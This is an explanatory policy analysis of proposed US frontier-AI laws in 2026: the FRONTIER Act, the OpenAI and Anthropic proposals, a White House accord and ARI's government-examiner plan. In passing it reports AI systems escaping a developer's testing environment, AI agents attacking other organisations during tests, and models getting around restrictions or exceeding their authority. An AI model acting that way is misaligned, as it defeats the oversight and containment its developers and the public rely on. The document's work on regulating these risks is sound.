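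The Under Secretary could reduce these problems through the bill's minimum requirements for assessments. These might make every IVO use the same scenarios and cautious assumptions, or set a maximum probability for the worst outcomes. Even without such rules, the bill would have an outsider make the judgement, whereas the EU's code leaves it first to the developer.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover everything the developer does with the model, or only certain customers, uses or safeguards. This power would apply to models in all three tiers.

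The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

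A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding based on current facts each time. The Secretary must lift an order, or part of one, once the activity it restricts no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then in the appeals court there. Judges would ask whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and rationally, which is an easier test for the government than having to persuade them to agree with the decision. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one has followed, except on constitutional claims.

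Each violation of an order could cost $10 million per day. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could face a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison. These penalties are large enough to influence a frontier developer, unlike the maximum fines in the state laws.

The power is open to abuse. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed kinds, and an imminent one as "present or impending", so a Secretary could claim that almost any model with a serious known hazard qualified, even if no disaster was close. An official chosen by the Secretary can run the hearing. If a company earned $20 billion a year from one model, a complete 45-day suspension would cost it about $2.5 billion in sales before an ordinary court challenge could begin. The main protections are the time limits, the duty to give reasons, and the requirement to send every order to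 Congress within three days.

The power could also be too weak. The Secretary does not have to act on an IVO's referral. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it, but others who have already downloaded a model's weights could keep running the model.

These orders would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it arguably did with Mythos and Fable in June, but it might still use them for other reasons, such as keeping advanced technology from foreign rivals.

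### What states could no longer require

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, or incident reporting. The ban would have no time limit. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy.

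The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers them, because a state could argue that its existing duties are not new. But section 9 forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules, and the summary would support the argument that Congress meant to displace the current laws.

The ban in section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Those duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, while the ban protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. If a company used biological data to train a small model that could help design pathogens, it would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and no state could require it to publish a plan for managing the risk.

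A further problem, raised in the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, is that the bill's ban on state laws could remain in force without its transparency duties. A court might strike down the duties, for example because they force companies to speak, and nothing in the bill would then end the ban. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that makes the ban depend on the duties.

Industry groups mainly object to having to follow many different laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses would find the resulting rules hardest to afford (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal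 government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The bill counts and the savings estimate cover state AI laws in general. The argument is weaker for frontier safety, because California, New York and Illinois have followed one template.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

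The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft's frontier duties would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Licensed auditors would have checked these companies every six months, with oversight from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

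Most of the opposition concerned the draft's effect on state law. For three years, the draft would have blocked state rules on the "development" of any AI model. Its definition of development, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), covered everything a developer does before deployment. The ban would therefore have applied well beyond catastrophic risk, to laws such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

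Two industry associations, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its preemption clause. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze.

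Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills that contained most of the draft. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In November Trahan began to change the rules again.

| Subject | Draft of June 2026 | H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Trahan's changes, reported in November 2026 |
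|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those on the development of AI models, for three years | Those in three areas of frontier safety, with no time limit | Only those weaker than the federal law |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | More kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Not reported |
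| AI systems that help build new models | No specific duty reported | No specific duty | Disclosure and audits |

The deadlines in the June draft come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The November changes come from a summary that Trahan released on the 19th and a Politico report, as described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month.

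The last row concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. H.R. 9925 covers this only indirectly, through its rules on internal use. A developer would have to summarise the catastrophic risks of using its models in-house, but would not have to say how much of its research those models do.

The new preemption clause would set a floor, meaning states could demand more than the federal law but not less. This would answer most of the objections to section 9, but courts would have to decide which state laws were stricter. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had died. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition of an incident would be narrower. The new text would need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties.

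### Supporters, opponents and the new Congress

The original bill has six sponsors, three from each party. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass. Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

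The narrower preemption clause won over some critics of the June draft. Public Knowledge endorsed the bill in August. In a statement republished by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption of state safeguards and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. A whistleblower channel matters because a developer's staff may be the only people who know that the company has misled an auditor.

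The people whose votes and support the bill needs still disagree about preemption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, would reject a federal law that limited how strictly states could regulate AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, and Anthropic has also proposed a rival draft.

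The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. This improves the prospects for Trahan's version. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December, and she may advance her version without him. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so she will need some Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is difficult to reconcile with a law that lets every state add stricter rules.

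Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. As of early December 2026, the House does not appear to have voted on the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election to act.

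## What developers have proposed and signed

OpenAI and Anthropic published rival proposals for a federal law eight days apart in June 2026. Both proposals would require developers to test for severe risks, publish the results and let outsiders check their work. The companies disagreed over whether anyone outside the developer should be able to stop a model. Anthropic later turned its proposal into a draft bill, which leaked in October and which many safety advocates attacked as too weak. By then both companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

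### OpenAI's seven requirements

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which the company released on 2 June, lists what a federal framework should include "at a minimum":

1. Developers evaluate their models for risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from loss of control, from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and from progress towards recursive self-improvement. They add safeguards and explain how they are managing the remaining risk.
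2. They publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions where necessary.
3. Large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.
4. Developers report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including unauthorised access to sensitive weights.
5. They protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders.
6. Employees can report serious concerns without retaliation.
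7. Companies face enforceable consequences for breaking the rules, and the law gives them no blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

Most of this comes from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states develop and refine a set of rules, then Congress adopts it nationally and preempts state laws on the same risks. Since the three states have followed one template, Congress would not have to choose between conflicting models. But preemption would also end the state experiments that OpenAI praises. Illinois could not have required an annual audit if Congress had adopted California's rules first and barred states from adding to them.

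OpenAI's blueprint leaves out the details that would decide how strict the law was, such as a compute threshold, a reporting deadline and the size of the fines. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

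Another gap in the incident duty is that it covers only deployed models. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked other organisations during tests, the companies could have argued that a rule worded this way did not apply. The duty also does not work well for models with published weights because, as Khan notes, the developer cannot observe what happens to them.

### Mandatory tests without a veto

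OpenAI proposes going beyond the state laws by giving a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, specialist staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release.

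CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer could release the model without CAISI's approval, but would have to publish the findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

If CAISI found that a patient user could get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with a dangerous pathogen, the developer could publish the finding, explain why it disagreed and release the model the same day. Khan therefore considers the test closer to advisory than mandatory. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but they can't undo a pandemic. The deadline would also weaken the rule most when CAISI was busiest.

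OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on responsibilities gradually and that safety should not depend on a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate case against putting a government censor between a company and its customers, but not that it justifies automatic permission after a missed deadline, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. The blueprint does include one commercial penalty for skipping the test, a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated frontier systems on government devices.

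A test before release also reveals little about models that a company uses only in-house. OpenAI proposes covering these with periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. The assessors would examine powerful internal models, security, and how much AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. Few such organisations exist, so CAISI would help fund them. Khan thinks government staff might do the job sooner and more independently, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

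The most serious practical problem is that Congress could displace the state laws immediately, while CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify assessors, so neither system would work in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until CAISI had shown it could carry out the evaluations.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that develop models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which California leaves in its lighter tier.

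Developers would have to assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. This list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the state laws include. Each developer would have to:

- publish and follow a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify compliance every year;
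- publish a system card when it releases a model that is materially more capable, or less well protected, than its earlier ones;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones;
- engage at least one qualified independent evaluator;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- protect weights and training systems from outsiders and insiders, and test those defences with simulated attacks;
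- give staff and contractors an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. The definition of an incident includes the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

The evaluator would do more than an Illinois auditor. It would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish its own view of whether the company had judged the risks correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that companies might seek out the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common fund could pay them. It also wants governments to explore licensing.

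Anthropic said there should "ultimately" be a way to block dangerous models, but offered a range of options for doing so. A government agency could act if:

- a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation;
- its evaluator was not independent or qualified;
- the evaluator had lacked time or access;
- the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

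The agency could then fine the company, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could limit this power by making the agency go to court, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, officials who thought an evaluator had been too lenient could intervene only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access.

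Anthropic said Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only on the same narrow subjects. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported this on 10 June as a call for a "rigorous" federal law.

### The draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill kept the main duties to test models, publish the results and use outside evaluators. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and several of its provisions fell short of what Anthropic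 had proposed in June.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government to develop standards, explore licensing and consider random assignment | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds for stopping it | Missing reports, a poor evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of catastrophe |
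| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers are covered, and possibly wider powers to make rules | No power for the department to set standards for evaluators or models |
| State laws | Displaced only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Displaced on disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and the suspension of models |

An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous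 AI* adds that the draft would bar every other federal agency and official from halting a model's development, release or internal use.

The judge would decide each question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Even with an evaluator's warning, the department would therefore have to prove the danger from the beginning, possibly while the model remained in use.

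The coverage test of $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending comes from the June framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). David Sacks, the former head of AI policy at the White House, complained that the draft's lower threshold for frontier models would affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. If the bill keeps the financial test from June, that fear is exaggerated, because few startups earn or spend that much.

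### Is the draft weaker than existing law?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophic risks than they are now, in an argument republished on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. He objected that states could no longer suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe, while the federal government would face an "absurdly high bar" before it could do so. The Commerce Department would have to explain why nothing short of an order would work. The court would have to weigh the harm of restricting the model, but the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model unrestricted.

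California and New York both dropped their proposed bans on releasing dangerous models, so states would mainly lose their courts' general power to issue injunctions. That power may still matter. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

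Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for going further than other developers. He also praised its provisions on auditors' access to information, though he thought they were unfinished. But he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on government rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, and was surprised that it did not require evaluators to have a licence. Without licensing, he expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome checks at the lowest price.

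The draft forbids payments that depend on the result, to protect evaluators' independence. This would not remove the incentive Bullock describes, because a developer could pay a fixed fee and still hire an evaluator with a reputation for leniency, and evaluators would know this.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the federal bill failed Anthropic's test for preemption. It was weaker than the June framework, and weaker than some state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He is right about the test, because Anthropic had said that a federal law should displace state rules only if it was as strong as the company's strongest proposals, and the draft has self-certified evaluators and gives no agency the power to halt a model.

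Bores and Mowshowitz also objected to the timing. The summer's incidents had increased support for stronger rules, so they saw no reason to offer Congress a compromise weaker than one already before it. Hashim noted some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on company security, automated AI research and models that escape containment. But if the risks changed, the department could not tighten the rules and the states could not fill the gap.

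### The risk of abuse by the executive

Bullock himself gave an argument for the weaker powers. A president could most easily abuse the authority to make rules and order emergency shutdowns against an AI company he disliked, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit both. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as CNA reports.

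Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is possible but thinks the government must be able to halt a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He prefers a formal power that can be challenged quickly in court to the improvised methods the administration used in June.

As a compromise between these positions, the June framework would let the agency impose a temporary restriction in an emergency. The restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. If that period were ten days, the agency could still stop a dangerous model on the first day, but a hostile official could do only limited damage without a judge's support.

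Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics on 18 October. He said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he conceded its wording on preemption was "not precise enough". He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. He said the company would also reconsider the thresholds for harm, which it had taken from California law, and work on rules against evaluator shopping.

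Cimino defended the use of courts by comparing it with the law on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that under that law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a faster procedure. Cimino also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

Cimino also said the new power would not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls, which the administration had used against Anthropic in June. This weakens the argument from abuse, because if the administration could do so again, the demanding court procedure would restrain the Commerce Department in a real emergency without protecting Anthropic from the kind of order it had already faced.

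### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published what he called "an early outline" of legislation. It moved towards the critics on several points. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules:

1. Developers assess the risks of internal training and use as well as release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out mandatory tests.
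3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future models.
5. The authorities can block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

Federal law would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and a company that followed the rules could still be sued for harm under ordinary liability law. The licensed testers and the federal minimum address two of the main objections to the October draft. But the outline leaves many details open, and the dispute over the draft was largely about details such as the standard of proof in court.

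The waiting period, the most novel proposal, would give people time to study a new model before it influenced the design of its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals, which is an argument for requiring the longer period by law.

Amodei rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

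### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

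The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that dismissed its auditor or ignored the auditor's findings would not be fined under the accord, and no authority could use it to stop a model. It adds an auditor to what companies promised in Seoul. Amodei welcomed the accord in November but argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

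Anthropic has since described several steps of its own. It has begun assessing the risks of training and using models internally, and evaluators already work inside the company. It also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. InfoCom reports that Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. These measures go further than the accord's three promises, but Anthropic chose them and can reverse them.

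### Where the companies agree and differ

In September Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the responses of the two companies, whose positions had moved closer. Both supported independent technical assessments and wanted developers to report more kinds of incident, including cases where a model gets around its restrictions or exceeds its authority. OpenAI's request for broader reporting would help close the gap in its June blueprint.

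They still disagreed about how to stop a model. On 15 October, Anthropic wrote that California's attorney general should be able to ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. This is hard to reconcile with the federal draft that leaked the next day, which would have prevented state courts from suspending models on those grounds. Anthropic may have wanted California to have this power only until Congress acted, but by then the company was asking Congress to remove it.

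On 20 October, OpenAI wrote that it preferred requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It argued that no single switch would suit every system. Depending on the problem, a company might need to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its access to tools or suspend a whole service. Such mechanisms would allow a faster and more precise response than a lawsuit, but they would rely on the developer to recognise the danger and act against its own commercial interests. The two proposals would work well together, with the developer required to act first and a court able to intervene if it did not.

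The companies also differ over who should pay evaluators and how often evaluations should happen. Anthropic told California that a state-run fund should pay evaluators, which would make it harder for developers to reward leniency. OpenAI wanted a yearly compliance audit, with separate technical assessments when serious risks appeared.

A Massachusetts bill caused a similar split, this time with Google and OpenAI on one side and Anthropic on the other, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The bill, which the state's Senate passed, would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic said the bill "raises the bar on AI safety", while OpenAI suggested a requirement like Illinois's instead.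 Illinois's auditors check compliance rather than the risks themselves, and do so once a year.

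## A proposal for government standards and government examiners

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had objected to parts of the FRONTIER Act, published its own plan for a federal law. The government would write the safety standards, and government examiners would check whether each developer met them. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials set minimum requirements, but would leave regular checks to private auditors and licensed IVOs.

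### Six minimum elements

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a post from shortly before the plan, lists what any federal law should contain at a minimum:

1. Developers advise on the safety standards but do not write them alone.
2. The standards are mandatory, and a government agency sets them, enforces them and penalises developers that fall short.
3. Each model must pass a substantive evaluation before it reaches the public. Testing continues after release, and the public can read the results.
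4. A clear procedure lets the authorities prohibit, restrict or pause a model that poses a substantial risk or whose developer has broken the rules.
5. Someone independent verifies that developers meet the standards. The government does this at first and may later share the work with private bodies it has approved.
6. Federal law displaces state law only if it meets the other five conditions, and then only on the specific functions that Congress has chosen to take over.

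ARI argued that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is true of the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring this, because IVOs would judge whether a developer's practices are adequate, but it may not oblige developers to act on what the IVOs find. The claim is too strong for the European Union, whose code bars signatories from releasing a model with unacceptable risks, although each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

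The sixth condition is also a bargaining position. Developers want one national law, and ARI would give them part of what they want only in return for strict federal rules.

### Who is covered, and for which risks

ARI's full blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It has no revenue test, so every duty would apply to a laboratory with high training costs and little income. The FRONTIER Act leaves such a laboratory in its lightest tier. But under ARI's blueprint, a company that stopped training new models could drop out of coverage while still selling a dangerous one.

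The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. The rules would apply to internal use as well as release.

Every developer's safety framework would have to address five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research and development;
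- harmful manipulation, including large influence operations by foreign states;
- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control.

The EU's code makes roughly the same list compulsory, except for automated research. The regulator could add to ARI's list but not remove anything from it, because Congress would have written all five items into the statute.

For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests for it and why those tests are sufficient. It would state which test results or model behaviour would trigger safeguards, and when it would notify the federal authorities. It would also have to specify in advance the conditions for stopping development or deployment of a model. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. This gives the developer a strong reason to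 settle the question early, but ARI sets no time limit, so a slow regulator could hold up a safe model.

### Standards that can only get safer

The regulator would update the minimum standards periodically, using developers' published commitments, independent research, CAISI's technical analysis and the examiners' findings. It could change the technical requirements but could never accept a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle.

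Suppose the standard requires 20 days of attempts to defeat a model's biological safeguards by hand, and researchers later show that an automated test finds the same weaknesses in two days. The regulator could then drop the 20-day rule because the public would be just as safe, but it could not do so merely because companies found the rule expensive.

This would stop companies from backing away from their own pledges, as some have done. However, it requires comparing safety margins, which is hard for a risk like loss of control. A regulator might also struggle to lower a standard it had set too high by mistake.

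ARI wants stronger measures by one developer to lead to stricter rules for all. A company might therefore keep quiet about a costly safeguard that could become compulsory. But a company that already used the safeguard would gain if its rivals had to pay for it too.

### Compliance, adequacy and three phases

Government teams would test each model against the federal standards and the thresholds in the developer's own framework. Another team would examine the company's safety practices. ARI wants both because each can uncover problems the other misses. For example, a test can show that a model crossed a threshold and the company did not respond, while an examination of company records can show that it never ran a test it had promised.

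The examiners would judge both compliance and adequacy. A framework would be adequate if it met the federal standards. ARI would let private bodies help with compliance, which it considers a technical check against a fixed text. It would not let them judge adequacy, because that judgement also shapes the next standards, and ARI thinks the government should make such decisions.

Private verifiers would join in three phases, separately for each kind of risk:

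| Phase | Who examines compliance |
|---|---|
| One | Government examiners only |
| Two | Government examiners and one accredited private verifier, which the developer chooses |
| Three | Two accredited private verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one by the government |

The regulator would have to certify, using fixed criteria, that enough qualified private verifiers existed before work moved to them. A developer might therefore have private verifiers for cyber risks while government staff still did all the work on biological ones. Even in the third phase, the government would keep a share of the examinations for every kind of risk so it could repeat a verifier's work and notice poor results. ARI expects private help to be needed because of the number of examinations, but it designed the plan to work even if a private market never develops.

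Developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no more than a set share of a verifier's income could come from one developer. If two assessments differed markedly, there would be a review. Verifiers might get some protection from lawsuits while government examiners worked alongside them, but that protection would shrink as the public came to depend on the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's protection for IVOs would not shrink in this way.

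### The comparison with bank supervision

ARI's model for the team that examines safety practices is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks. A standing team follows the same bank all year and sees its confidential records, so it can question a risky decision when the bank makes it. An auditor who visits an AI company once a year might arrive after the company had trained a model, used it internally for months and released it.

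Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with numerical requirements that regulators have refined over decades, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the risk that an AI model will escape control. Even with that advantage, bank supervision can fail, as it did when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after its supervisors had identified weaknesses in how it managed risk. Examiners also become used to the companies they watch, so ARI would rotate them and restrict moves between the regulator and the industry.

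### Reports on automated research

Each developer would send the government a confidential quarterly report on how much of its research AI systems were doing. ARI adapted the idea from the reports that publicly traded companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It singles out the risk from automated research because such research could speed up progress towards all the other dangers until standards and examinations could not keep pace. Most of the evidence on whether that is happening is inside the companies.

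The reports would rely on figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the systems had replaced, would only supplement these. Developers would also report what share of the systems' output a person had reviewed, and whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge it and could intervene before others built on it. Without these details, a company could claim that people had checked every result when they had only clicked to approve thousands of them.

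If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to notify the government within four business days of discovering the change. Suppose a new model let a company raise the share of its research computing that runs without human direction from 10 to 40 percent in a week. Under a quarterly rule alone, officials might not learn of this for three months. But the regulator would still have to define a material change, and the share of computing power could be a misleading measure, since a system might make an important discovery with very little computing power.

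The public would see summaries of the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a yearly report combining the companies' data. ARI would not let the government penalise a developer just for making a truthful report, though the findings could lead to stricter reporting duties or show that the developer had broken its own framework.

### The 72-hour order

If a danger arose that the standards had not anticipated, senior officials named in the law could halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a model already in use. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A three-day suspension would cost a developer about one-fifteenth as much in lost sales as a 45-day suspension, which is how long a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last.

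However, the order could last much longer than 72 hours because it would stay in force while the court considered the request. ARI would end it after a further fixed period if the court had not ruled, but does not specify how long. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. If ARI means this phrase as courts normally use it when reviewing government agencies, the government could defend the order more easily than under Anthropic's draft bill, which requires a judge to decide without deferring to officials.

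Under ARI's proposed law, a company could satisfy a state rule by meeting a federal one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still demand more, and passing an examination would not protect a company from lawsuits. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Can the government hire enough examiners?

CAISI has some of the experience needed for the plan. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent institute, NIST. Developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, though, and cover testing and research rather than an examination of a company's whole safety programme.

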